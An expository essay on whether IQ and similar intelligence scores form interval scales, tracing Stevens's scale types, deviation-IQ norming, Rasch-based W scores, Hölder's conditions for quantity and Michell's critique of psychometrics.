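# Whether psychometric measurement theory can support interval-scale intelligence scores for machines and humans

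## What does an interval scale claim, and how does an IQ score get its points?

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 is the same change in temperature as the rise from 20 to 30. Psychometricians, who build and study mental tests, have disagreed for most of a century over whether intelligence scores have this property. The same question now arises for AI systems, which researchers rate on indices of general capability, by the length of the tasks they can finish, and sometimes by IQ.

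Suppose four adults have IQs of 85, 100, 130 and 145. The gap between the lower two is 15 points, and so is the gap between the upper two. If IQ is an interval scale, both gaps represent the same difference in intelligence. If it shows only order, the scores rank the four adults but don't show how far apart they are. Much ordinary use of test scores depends on which of these is true. According to *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012), unless a gain from 15 to 20 on a school test represents the same learning as a gain from 25 to 30, conclusions about average achievement, or about which group of students gained more, depend on arbitrary choices in making the scale.

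### Stevens's four kinds of scale

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced this vocabulary in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was replying to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and had ended up disagreeing about the word "measurement". Stevens defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, which later critics thought far too generous. He then classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. These changes are called admissible transformations.

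On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any relabeling is admissible as long as different players keep different numbers. On an ordinal scale the numbers show order, and any change that preserves the order is admissible. Stevens's examples of ordinal scales included the hardness of minerals and scales of intelligence. On an interval scale, the only admissible change is to multiply every number by a positive constant and add a constant, so that x becomes ax + b. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and the only admissible change is to multiply by a positive constant, as in changing feet to inches.

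Temperature shows why the interval rule has this form. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86. The steps between readings are equal on both scales, at 10 degrees each in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit. The conversion does change ratios. 20 is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. Squaring the Celsius readings gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps their order but makes the steps 300 and 500, so the result is no longer an interval scale.

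Stevens turned this into a test. If a scale serves its purpose just as well after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not an interval scale. Squaring the IQ scores of the four adults gives 7,225, 10,000, 16,900 and 21,025. Nobody changes rank, and a school that admits children above 130 can admit the same children above 16,900. But the two 15-point gaps become 2,775 and 4,125. Squaring can also reverse a comparison of averages. Take one pair of people with IQs of 85 and 115, and another pair who both score 101. The second pair has the higher average, 101 against 100. After squaring, the first pair does, 10,225 against 10,201. Anyone who claims that the second pair is more intelligent on average must therefore claim that IQ points, not their squares, are the right units.

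For this reason Stevens thought that means and standard deviations strictly require an interval scale, while a median needs only order. He did not want to forbid averaging ordinal scores, since it often led to fruitful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Many statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have rejected his rules about which statistics go with which scale. That dispute is about what analysts may compute, and it does not settle whether two 15-point gaps are equal amounts of anything.

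### From right answers to IQ points

The first IQs were quotients. A tester worked out a child's mental age, the age at which the average child performs equally well, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The unit was a year of mental growth, but the same lead in years produced different scores at different ages. A two-year lead gave a six-year-old an IQ of 133 and a twelve-year-old one of 117. The method failed for adults, because test performance stops rising with age while the divisor keeps growing. Starting with David Wechsler's scales around 1940, the major tests kept the name and the average of 100 but replaced the quotient with a comparison between the test-taker and people of the same age. This score is called the deviation IQ, and it is what "IQ" now means.

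An IQ score starts as a raw score, usually a count of correct answers, which means little by itself. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, a teaching module for test developers, give the example of two students who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly, in different years and on different versions of a test. If one version was easier, the student who took it might get a scale score of 14 and the other student 15. Developers of an IQ test also want to know how unusual a score is, so they give the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results determine what each score means.

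The conversion then takes three steps. The developer finds the proportion p of the norm group, at the test-taker's age, that scored lower. Next comes the matching normal quantile z, the point on a standard bell curve with that same proportion of the area to its left. The last step stretches and shifts the result to a convenient range:

z = Φ⁻¹(p), IQ = 100 + 15z

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it turns a proportion into a position on the curve. One unit of z is one standard deviation.

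| Share of the norm group scoring lower | z | IQ | Share of the norm group in the 15 points just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | −1 | 85 | 13.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 34.1% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 115 | 34.1% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 130 | 13.6% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 145 | 2.1% |

Suppose a norm group of 1,000 ten-year-olds takes a test of 60 questions. A child with 42 right answers scores higher than 841 of them, which gives z = 1 and an IQ of 115. A child with 43 scores higher than 885, for an IQ of 118, and a child with 44 scores higher than 903, for an IQ of about 119.5. Going from 42 to 43 right answers therefore adds three IQ points, and going from 43 to 44 adds about 1.5. The difficulty of the questions affects IQ only through the number of ten-year-olds who get each score.

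The normal curve therefore sets the spacing. Moving from 85 to 100 takes a person past 341 members of a norm group of 1,000, and moving from 130 to 145 takes a person past 21. Both moves earn 15 points because each covers one standard deviation, and the bell curve is much thinner between two and three standard deviations above its centre. If a developer reported plain percentiles, the first step would be 34 points and the second 2. Matching the same ranks to a curve with a longer upper tail could make the second step larger than the first. For instance, the formula 100 × e^(0.15z) gives the four adults scores of 86, 100, 135 and 157, with gaps of about 14 and 22. All these scales rank people in the same order, and test-takers' answers give no reason to prefer one scale over another.

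A reasonable argument for using the normal curve is that traits influenced by many small causes, such as height, often have roughly normal distributions. If intelligence, expressed in equal units, is normally distributed among people of the same age, then matching ranks to the normal curve recovers those units. But the procedure cannot test this assumption, because it produces a bell curve from raw scores of almost any distribution. The bell-shaped chart of IQ scores is therefore not evidence that intelligence is normally distributed.

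The norm group matters as much as the curve. Tong and Kolen stress that the choice of group strongly influences what the scores mean. Average test performance rose during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Publishers periodically tested new samples and set the new average to 100, so the same answers then earned a lower IQ than before. Norm groups also include few people with high scores. The Woodcock-Johnson V, the current edition of an American battery of ability and achievement tests, has norms from 5,837 people. LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, report a target of 250 people in each age group. In a representative group of that size, about six people would have an IQ above 130 and probably nobody would have one above 145. Scores this high depend more on the assumed curve than on comparison with actual people.

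### The trait behind the score

Psychologists treat right answers on a test as signs of a latent trait, an unobserved attribute, such as ability, that a statistical model infers from the answers. For intelligence, the usual candidate is the general factor, or g. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others, and g is the single statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations. The general ability score of the Woodcock-Johnson V, its nearest equivalent to a full IQ, combines eight tests, including vocabulary, matrix puzzles, story recall and rapid number matching. Verbal analogies had the strongest relation to g in the norm sample. LaForte and colleagues say they mean g as a statistical factor and make no claim about a property of the brain.

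Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that connect a latent trait to each single answer. A response function turns the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b, into a probability of success. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the function is logistic:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher. These units are called logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by e, or about 2.72. More general models also include a separate discrimination for each question, which is how steeply its response function rises.

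When ability is measured in logits, the unit is defined by how the chance of success changes as questions get harder, and the logistic curve fixes its size. The bell curve, which sets the spacing of IQ scores, plays no part in this definition. Whether a logit is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale is a separate dispute.

### Scores on a growth scale

The Woodcock-Johnson tests report both kinds of number, which makes them a useful case. Alongside the standard scores with their average of 100, they give a W score, a Rasch ability estimate in friendlier units. For the untimed achievement tests of the previous edition, *Assessment Service Bulletin Number I* describes how the developers used the Rasch model to place the questions of each test on a common scale of W difficulty before choosing which would go into each published form. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency*,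 a chapter of an online textbook by the psychologist W. Joel Schneider, gives the conversion from logits:

W = (20 / ln 9) × θ + 500

The multiplier, about 9.1, makes the probabilities round numbers at gaps of 10 and 20 points. Someone whose ability is 20 W points above a question's difficulty has a 90% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 75% at 10 points above, 50% when the two are equal, 25% at 10 points below and 10% at 20 points below. Suppose a child has a W score of 460 and the average for the child's age is 500. Questions that an average child of that age answers correctly 90% of the time have a difficulty of 480, so the child, who is 20 points below that, answers them correctly 10% of the time. A 40-point gap has the same consequence between 520 and 560, provided the Rasch model describes the answers.

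A W score isn't adjusted for age, and typical W scores rise steeply through childhood before levelling off. To convert W scores to standard scores, LaForte and colleagues estimated the median W at each age and two measures of spread, one for the lower half of the age group and one for the upper half. The standard score is 100 at the median and changes by 15 points for each unit of spread above or below it, using the spread on that side of the median.

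Under this arrangement, W scores and standard scores cannot both be interval scales of the same ability unless the spreads are constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that at some age the lower spread is 15 W points and the upper spread is 12. A person 15 W points below the median then scores 85, and a person 12 W points above it scores 115. The two people are equally far from the median in standard scores but not in W, so at most one of the two scales has equal units here. The same conflict arises between ages. The spreads change as children grow, so 15 points of IQ may cover a different number of W points at age six than at forty.

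The spacing of points also depends on judgement. The Woodcock-Johnson team checked that the median standard score in the norm sample was close to 100, and that the 10th and 90th percentiles were close to 81 and 119, as a normal curve requires. They also wanted the medians to rise smoothly with age to a single peak and then decline. Where the curves did not fit these aims, the team adjusted them by hand. Where the two aims conflicted, they favoured the expected shape of growth, reasoning that any sample represents the population imperfectly. This is a sensible way to make norms, but it means that the value of a point partly reflects what the developers expected to see.

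The general ability score starts from the plain average of the W scores on the eight tests. This average assumes that a W point is the same amount at every level, and it adds the assumption that a W point of story recall can stand in for a W point of matrix reasoning. LaForte and colleagues defend equal weights on practical grounds. In the data for the previous edition, equally weighted scores correlated almost perfectly with scores whose weights varied by age. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler sum, but it is little evidence that the units are equal, because scores can correlate very highly and still have differently spaced steps, especially far from the average.

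### What test makers and researchers claim

Some test makers say that IQ is an interval scale. In *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, Warne (2025), chief scientist of the company behind the RIOT IQ test, writes that the difference between IQs of 80 and 90 is the same as the difference between 110 and 120, so researchers may add and average the scores. He also writes that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, because an IQ of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence. That argument is sound, but it shows only that IQ is not a ratio scale. IQ could still be ordinal, because ordinal scales also lack a true zero. To support the claim that the steps are equal, Warne cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's 1998 book on the general factor and offers no test of his own.

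The way developers classify IQ scores suggests a less favourable answer. Tong and Kolen list intelligence test scores among the normalised scores, which a developer has transformed to fit a normal distribution, together with a school-testing measure called the normal curve equivalent. *Test Scaling and Value Added* argues that normal curve equivalents are not an interval scale of achievement because they take no account of how difficult the questions are. It rejects percentiles as an interval scale too, along with simple counts of right answers when the questions differ in difficulty. A deviation IQ in the usual form is calculated in the same way as a normal curve equivalent, with a different mean and standard deviation, so the objection applies to it as well.

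The most detailed criticism concerns a test of school learning that reports standard scores with the average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 familiar from IQ tests. Its developers say these scores have equal intervals. In *Evaluation of the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test-Fourth Edition as a Measurement Instrument*, Beaujean and Parkin (2022) found that the technical manual offers no support for this claim and too little data for anyone else to check it. They regard such unsupported claims as common among psychological tests.

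Their argument is conceptual and starts with the raw score. On a test of 12 questions, there are 495 different ways to get exactly four right. The questions differ in content and difficulty, so two people with the same total may have different levels of skill, and totals may not even rank people correctly. By their account, the battery's standard score is calculated by subtracting the average from the raw score, dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying by 15 and adding 100. This linear conversion changes the zero and the unit but keeps the relative spacing of the raw scores, so if the raw scores lack equal intervals, the standard scores lack them too. This argument does not apply to normalised IQs, because matching scores to the bell curve changes their spacing, but the new spacing comes from the curve and the norm group.

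Beaujean and Parkin's broader point applies to both kinds of score. A standard deviation describes how widely a group's scores spread out, which does not make it a fixed amount of the skill. In their illustration, the average child entering kindergarten can add single digits, while a child one standard deviation lower can identify numerals. In the last year of school, the average student can solve algebraic equations, while a student one standard deviation lower is probably struggling with fractions. Both gaps are 15 points. A test maker could answer that standard scores are meant to have equal steps only within one age group, which the illustration does not disprove. But that narrower claim would still lack support, and it would give up any comparison of a young child's gap with a teenager's.

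Other researchers accept the interval reading as a working assumption. *Variable Scale Types*, another chapter of Schneider's textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, says that most psychological assessment uses ordinal scales that testers transform and then treat as interval scales. Schneider does the same "as an act of faith", with some caution while he waits for better evidence. He also thinks that IRT can bring scores close to an interval scale only if the underlying trait has interval structure. Stevens took a similar view in 1946. He thought psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales".

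Beaujean and Parkin say that to justify an interval scale rather than take it on faith, a test maker has to show that the attribute is a quantity, and then that the scores preserve its quantitative structure. Norming a test shows neither, however large the sample. They note that until the middle of the twentieth century, most people who considered the matter thought nobody could make such a case for a psychological attribute.

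## What must an attribute be like to be measured in equal units?

The demand that test makers first show an attribute to be a quantity comes from the classical view of measurement, which the psychologist Joel Michell, a persistent critic of psychometrics, has defended since 1990. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) defines measurement as discovering or estimating the ratio between one level of an attribute and a unit of that same attribute. For example, a plank is 3 metres long because its length is three times the length of a metre.

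Such ratios require an attribute whose levels can be added. One length is three times another if three copies of the shorter, laid end to end, equal the longer. If an attribute's levels have only an order, it is meaningless to say that one level is three times another or that two differences between levels are equal.

An interval scale requires slightly less, because only the differences between levels must add. With calendar dates, for example, adding the years 1990 and 2010 is meaningless, but the 20 years between them and the next 20 years make 40. For the four adults with IQs of 85, 100, 130 and 145, the step from 85 to 130 would have to consist of the step from 85 to 100 plus a step exactly twice as large from 100 to 130.

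### Hölder's conditions

The German mathematician Otto Hölder worked out in 1901 what an attribute must be like to be measured in equal units. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) lists the ten conditions. The letters stand for levels of the attribute, such as particular lengths.

| | In words | In symbols | Expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If one level exceeds a second, and the second a third, the first exceeds the third | if a > b and b > c, then a > c | order |
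| 2 | Two levels cannot each exceed the other | if a > b, then not b > a | order |
| 3 | Of two different levels, one exceeds the other | if a ≠ b, then a > b or b > a | order |
| 4 | Two levels are equal, or a third level makes up the difference | exactly one holds: a = b; a = b + c for some c; b = a + c for some c | additivity |
| 5 | A whole exceeds its part | a + b > a | additivity |
| 6 | The sequence of adding makes no difference | a + b = b + a | additivity |
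| 7 | The grouping makes no difference | a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c | additivity |
| 8 | Any two levels have a sum | for any a and b there is a c = a + b | additivity |
| 9 | There is no smallest level | for any a there is a b < a | order |
| 10 | There are no gaps | every non-empty set of levels with an upper bound has a least upper bound | order |

Conditions 1 to 3 define a simple order, and an attribute that meets only these can support an ordinal scale. Conditions 4 to 10 define a continuous quantity. They imply the first three, but an attribute can be ordered without being a quantity. Conditions 9 and 10 are stated only in terms of greater and less. Michell points out that continuity, the tenth condition, does not distinguish a quantity from an order, so evidence that a trait varies smoothly is not evidence that it is a quantity.

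The plus sign means that one level consists entirely of two others that do not overlap, not that numbers are being added. With rods, people can check some of the conditions by hand. If a rod matches rods y and z laid end to end, it should also match them laid in the opposite order, as condition 6 requires. But Michell does not require that anyone be able to join the objects themselves. Two cups of water at 20 degrees do not make a cup at 40 degrees, yet temperature is a quantity. Physicists established this indirectly, through theories that connect temperature with other things they could measure.

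Hölder proved that if an attribute meets the conditions, the ratio of any two of its levels, a and b, is a positive real number r, so that a = r × b and r is the measure of a in units of b. Numbers therefore apply to lengths because lengths meet the conditions. Whether a given attribute meets them is a question of fact, and on Michell's account researchers who want to measure it have two tasks. The scientific task is to test whether the attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task, which makes sense only afterwards, is to build a procedure that estimates its amounts, and norming an IQ test is part of this task.

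### Order is half of quantity

Michell compares ratios to show how much more structure a quantity has than an order. For four levels a, b, c and d, labelled so that a is at least as great as c, he asks whether the ratio a:b is at least as great as c:d.

Sometimes the order of the levels is enough to show which ratio is larger. If b is no greater than d, then a:b has a larger first term than c:d and a second term that is no larger, so it cannot be the smaller ratio. With lengths of a = 8, b = 2, c = 6 and d = 3, a:b is 4 and c:d is 2. Any other lengths in the same order would also make a:b larger.

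If b is greater than d, order alone does not determine whether a:b or c:d is greater. With a = 8, b = 4, c = 6 and d = 2, the ratios are 2 and 3, so c:d is greater. With a = 8, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 2, the ratios are about 2.7 and 2, so a:b is greater. In both cases the order from longest to shortest is a, c, b, d. Telling the cases apart requires Euclid's rule, which compares multiples. In the second case, one copy of a (8) exceeds two copies of b (6), but one copy of c (4) does not exceed two copies of d (4), so a:b is above 2 and c:d is not. Taking copies means adding levels, which is impossible for an attribute that has only order.

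Swapping b and d turns a comparison that order decides into one that it leaves open, so the two kinds are equally numerous. Michell concludes that order is half of quantity and additive structure is the other half. The exact fraction depends on how he counts, which is tricky with infinitely many ratios, but his argument requires only that order leave some comparisons open.

The same division applies to differences between scores. The ranking of the test-takers is enough to show that the gap between IQs of 85 and 130 is greater than the gap between 85 and 100, because the first gap contains the second. On an interval scale, the gap from 85 to 100 must also equal the gap from 130 to 145. Neither of these gaps contains the other, so no amount of evidence about who is more able than whom could show that they are equal.

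In *The psychometricians' fallacy* (2009), Michell gives that name to the mistake of concluding that an attribute is quantitative because it is ordinal, and he argues that most founders of psychometrics made it. The mistake is easy to make because people ordinarily describe a large difference in any quality as a distance, and the numerals on an ordinal scale can always be subtracted, whether or not the result corresponds to anything in the attribute.

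### The Ferguson Committee

The argument about mental quantities began with sensation. The German scientist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and in 1860 he published methods that most early psychologists accepted as mental measurement. He arranged stimuli so that each was just noticeably stronger than the one before, then counted the steps, treating each as one unit of sensation. The physiologist Johannes von Kries replied in 1882 that sensations do not add, so it is meaningless to call one ten times as intense as another. This was an early form of the quantity objection, which holds that mental attributes can be greater or less but have no amounts.

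Michell thinks Fechner never answered this question. Counting steps measures an attribute only if two equal steps together make a difference twice as great as one, and listeners' judgments could contradict this. Suppose a listener hears seven tones of rising loudness and judges the step from tone 1 to tone 2 equal to the step from 5 to 6, and the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 6 to 7. If differences in loudness add, the listener should also judge the step from 1 to 3 equal to the step from 5 to 7. Fechner saw no need to test this, because he thought it self-evident that equal steps add up.

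Critics within psychology repeated the objection for decades with little effect. In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists, which Michell calls the Ferguson Committee and to which Stevens later replied. In their final report in 1940, its 19 members used the sone scale of loudness as their example. Stevens and a colleague had published this scale in 1938, building it from people's judgments of the loudness ratios between pairs of tones.

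The strictest members followed the physicist Norman Campbell, whose theory the psychologist T. W. Reese explained to his colleagues soon afterwards in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (1943). Campbell required experiments to show both order and addition. With weights, for instance, a researcher calls one object 1, finds another that balances it, puts the two in the same pan, and assigns 2 to anything that balances the pair. Two of these together balance a 4. Scales that establish only order can have very uneven intervals. On the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, later hardness tests showed a larger gap between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9.

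The sone scale failed Campbell's standard because nobody had shown what adding two sensations would mean. One committee member held that until someone did, any law connecting sensation with stimulus was "not merely false" but "in fact meaningless". Another, J. Guild, complained that calling such procedures measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". The members accepted that new facts might change their opinion, but they knew of no experimental method in general use that could establish such facts.

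### Stevens's definition

According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Campbell wondered why psychologists did not accept the obvious conclusion about loudness scales. Stevens replied that he might as well ask why the psychologist does not "go quietly off to limbo". Stevens defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", which he presented as a paraphrase of Campbell. In Reese's account, however, Campbell required numerals to follow scientific laws, meaning relations that experiments had demonstrated. Replacing laws with rules removed the requirement that the sone scale had failed to meet. McGrane (2015), in *Stevens' forgotten crossroads*, similarly finds that Stevens borrowed selectively from Campbell's approach and others.

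Stevens argued correctly that measurement doesn't depend on physically joining things. He said that with three suitably built balances one could make a set of standard weights without ever placing two in the same pan. Michell agrees that joining is unnecessary, but disagrees with Stevens about what makes a scale an interval scale. For Michell, the structure of the attribute determines which transformations are admissible. Stevens was an operationist, meaning that he took a scientific concept to be nothing more than the procedures researchers use to apply it. If a listener who is asked to judge ratios calls one tone half as loud as another, then on this view the procedure itself supplies the ratio. Psychometricians similarly reasoned that because testers routinely rescale scores with linear formulas, the scores must form an interval scale. Michell objects that the attribute determines which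 formulas are admissible, so a tester's habit of using only linear ones is not evidence about ability.

Stevens's definition of measurement is so broad that Social Security numbers count as measurements of people. His classification of scales is stricter. He wrote that an interval scale needs an empirical operation for determining that intervals are equal. A psychologist who applied that requirement literally would have had to look for evidence of equal steps before calling IQ an interval scale.

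Most textbooks repeated Stevens's definition. Michell examined 44 psychology books that defined measurement, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's form, and none had anything like the classical definition. The sample is small and comes from one European university library, but the result fits how testers wrote about their work.

### The charge of pathological science

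Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it, and then ignores or disguises the fact that it is untested. He argues that psychometrics meets both conditions. Its theories assume that abilities, personality traits and attitudes are quantities, and he could find no research programme that tested this assumption. He says Stevens's definition of measurement disguises the lack of testing, because anyone who accepts it can call a test a measuring instrument without asking whether there is anything to measure.

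Michell's charge is narrower than its name suggests, because he claims only that nobody knows whether intelligence comes in amounts. In *Measurement in Psychology*, his 1999 history of the subject, he concludes that psychologists adopted the defective definition in good faith. He also acknowledges that a few researchers ran relevant experiments, mostly on sensation, and that mainstream psychologists took little notice.

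Michell traces the field's behavior to the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers such as Descartes treated the physical world as quantitative and placed whatever they could not measure in the mind. Measurement came to be seen as the mark of science, and psychology seemed to lack it. Nineteenth-century psychologists therefore had a strong reason to claim that they could measure, and Michell describes psychophysics as their ticket back into science. Mental testing added a practical incentive. By 1922 testers were examining three million children a year, and schools, armies and employers were more likely to trust a measurement than a test. After the Second World War, psychologists also competed with physical scientists for government research grants, and looking quantitative helped.

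This history is plausible, but it is harder to establish than the omission it tries to explain. Michell worked from published writings, which show what psychologists said more clearly than why they said it. Norman Cliff, a psychologist who regretted the neglect of modern measurement theory, suggested in 1992 that psychologists avoided it because its mathematics was too difficult, it had produced few striking results, and it handled error in data badly. Michell replies that Cliff overlooked the effect of Stevens's definition, which makes such work seem irrelevant from the start. Both explanations could be true, but psychologists' motives are no evidence about whether ability is a quantity.

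He returned to the subject in *Thorndike's Credo*, about the American psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who wrote in 1918 that "whatever exists at all exists in some amount". Michell treats this as a metaphysical assumption that psychometricians absorbed without noticing. If everything that exists has an amount, then every ordered attribute is a quantity, and the psychometricians' fallacy becomes a valid inference. It also seems to follow that researchers can extract an interval scale from ordinal data if they find the right method. The credo affects how psychologists interpret wrong answers too. Suppose one person solves only the first two questions of a test and another solves only the third and fourth. Their answers alone do not show who is more able. Someone who believes that ability must lie along a single line will assume that one person is more able or that they are exactly equal, and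 will treat any conflicting pattern as error. Michell suggests that the two might instead have different abilities, neither greater than the other.

Michell says that to clear themselves of pathology, psychometricians need only admit that they are assuming a quantity and that someone will have to investigate that assumption. Schneider comes close to meeting this standard because he admits that he takes interval scales on faith, whereas Warne states flatly that IQ points have equal steps and so does not meet it.

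Supporting an interval scale would take much more. It would require a theory of the levels of ability that a test taps, explaining which features of two problems, or of the mental steps in solving them, make one demand exactly twice the ability of the other. Michell says that psychologists have theories of why one problem is harder than another, but none that explain such exact ratios. He calls it second best to test whether patterns of right and wrong answers behave as additive quantities should.

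### Replies

Michell argues that psychologists' own theories commit them to the older meaning of "measurement", so they cannot defend a new definition by saying they may define the word as they like. In the theory of the general factor, for example, a person's score on each test is a multiple of the person's level of g, plus other terms. This multiplication and addition make sense only if g comes in amounts, so a psychologist who uses the equation has assumed that g is a quantity, however they define measurement.

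Other psychologists appeal to usefulness. Truman Kelley, a former student of Thorndike, wrote in 1929 that mental tests measure something, "we may or may not care what", and that they help to predict what people will do. Michell agrees that tests predict, but argues that prediction needs only a statistical relation between scores and outcomes, not measurement. Barrett, in *Barrett View #5*, adds that researchers can find the relations between IQ scores and outcomes with statistics that use only the order of the scores. A college that finds good students by admitting its highest scorers has therefore not shown that the test has equal units. Usefulness is a good defence of testing, but it does not support the claim that a 15-point gap is the same amount everywhere on the scale.

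The psychometrician Susan Embretson made a subtler version of this argument in 2006. She granted that psychological attributes have "no natural metric" and found it hard to see how most of them could ever get one. But she argued that when answers fit the Rasch model, a given gap between two people's scores corresponds to the same ratio between their odds of success on every question, which is useful whatever the underlying attribute is like. Michell replies that usefulness is no reason to accept an empirical claim as true. The two positions are compatible as long as Embretson's defenders claim only equal steps in the odds of success, not equal amounts of ability.

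The Dutch psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued that Michell's charge does not apply to item response theory, because researchers test its models against data. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was criticising psychometricians, not models.

The psychologist Alexander Lovie called Michell's picture of science hard-nosed and outdated. He was following the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists normally work inside a framework they do not question. Michell accepts that researchers have to take a great deal for granted, since nobody can test everything at once, and objects only when they treat an assumption as beyond question.

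Measurement theorists who take the classical demand seriously are often more hopeful than the Ferguson Committee was. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a chapter in a handbook named after Stevens, agrees with the critics that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but rejects their conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Its case rests on half a century of work on detecting quantity without physically adding anything, for example by checking cancellation conditions for signs of addition in patterns of order.

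Some critics think Michell concedes too much. Uher (2021), in *Psychometrics is not measurement*, argues that psychometrics is only data modelling, and that even Michell blurs a distinction by using "order" both for ranking magnitudes and for classifying things under increasingly broad headings. Uher starts from metrology, the science of measurement in physics and engineering. A thermometer measures temperature because a documented chain of physical connections links the object's temperature, through the expansion of the mercury, to the number someone reads. A second chain, made up of calibrations, makes a degree mean the same thing everywhere.

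Uher's harshest criticism is of questionnaires that ask people to rate themselves, where each person decides privately what "often" or "agree" means. Intelligence tests do better on this point, since everyone agrees which answers are correct. But Uher notes that different mental processes can produce the same right answer. On her account, even with evidence that intelligence is a quantity, test makers could not justify reading IQ points as amounts of it without also tracing how a person's intelligence produces the score.

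## Could intelligence have an order but no amounts?

Critics who deny that IQ is an interval scale may be making either of two claims. The milder one is that nobody has shown that existing tests have equal units. If that is the only problem, the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 and the gap between 130 and 145 are both definite amounts of intelligence, but nobody yet knows whether they are equal. The stronger claim, the quantity objection, is that intelligence has no amounts. If so, there is no fact about whether the gaps are equal for a future test to discover.

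People often confuse these claims because they explain ordinal scales in terms of ignorance. Someone who sees photographs of two crowds may know which is larger without knowing by how many people. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi points out in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that this kind of ignorance is possible only if the amounts exist. Similarly, anyone who objects that scores might rise with the logarithm of a trait rather than linearly has already assumed that the trait is a quantity, because only quantities have logarithms.

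### From sensations to abilities

The objection is older than psychology. Medieval followers of Aristotle held that a body growing hotter loses one quality of heat and acquires another, rather than gaining more of the same thing. They were wrong about temperature, but nineteenth-century critics made a similar argument against Fechner's measurement of sensation. The French mathematician Jules Tannery wrote in 1875 that whatever increases a quantity must be of the same kind as what was already there. A metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred. But if an object in someone's hand keeps getting hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually becomes pain, which is a different kind of feeling. Von Kries thought that equating two increases in sensation made no more sense than asking what length equals a second of time. The American psychologist Edwin Boring, who did not accept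 the argument, named it the "quantity objection" in 1921.

Alfred Binet, who devised the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon in 1905, had similar doubts about his own test. He wrote that it did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence but produced "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, suggests that Binet was drawing on the French debate about sensation, though he admits he has no direct evidence. Binet thought the hierarchy was as good as a measure for practical purposes.

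Michell had earlier accused psychometricians of failing to test whether mental attributes are quantities. In papers from 2009 to 2012 he argued that abilities probably are not quantities. His central idea is the heterogeneous order, in which the levels can be ranked but the differences between them are of different kinds. He takes an example from Immanuel Kant, in which the concepts human, primate, mammal and vertebrate run from more specific to more general. The difference between humans and other primates is of a different kind from the difference between primates and other mammals, so neither difference is larger than the other, and they are not equal either.

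Suppose three children take an arithmetic test. Ana adds small numbers by counting on her fingers. Ben can do that too, and has memorised his addition tables. Clara can do everything Ben can, and she understands place value, so she can add numbers of any length. Clara is ahead of Ben, and Ben is ahead of Ana. But Ben's lead comes from memorising facts and Clara's comes from learning a method, so on Michell's view it is meaningless to ask which lead is bigger. Things would be different if Ben also counted on his fingers but did it twice as fast as Ana, because he would then have more of the same thing.

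Michell thinks that every test of ability resembles the first case. A harder mathematics question usually requires different knowledge, skills or strategies, not just more of what an easier question requires. He also cites a scale of independence in old age that lists twelve activities, from climbing stairs to controlling the bowels. People usually lose these abilities in roughly the same order, so the scale ranks them. But Michell says they lose one activity after another, not equal portions of a uniform substance called independence.

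If Michell is right, teaching that takes a child from Ana's level to Ben's may do nothing to take a child from Ben's level to Clara's, because different causes operate at different levels. The best report of a test result would then describe what the person can do, rather than give a number. Michell adds that a heterogeneous order could produce answers that fit an item response model, once the model treats unexpected answers as errors, so a good fit would not refute him.

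### Four versions of the objection

Larroulet Philippi divides the quantity objection into four versions.

One version of the objection requires a quantity to be extensive, meaning that an object's amount of it comes from the amounts in its parts, as a planet's mass does. Boring summarised the whole objection this way when he described critics as complaining that a strong sensation does not contain weaker ones. Larroulet Philippi rejects this version because temperature and density are not extensive either, and nobody doubts that they are quantities.

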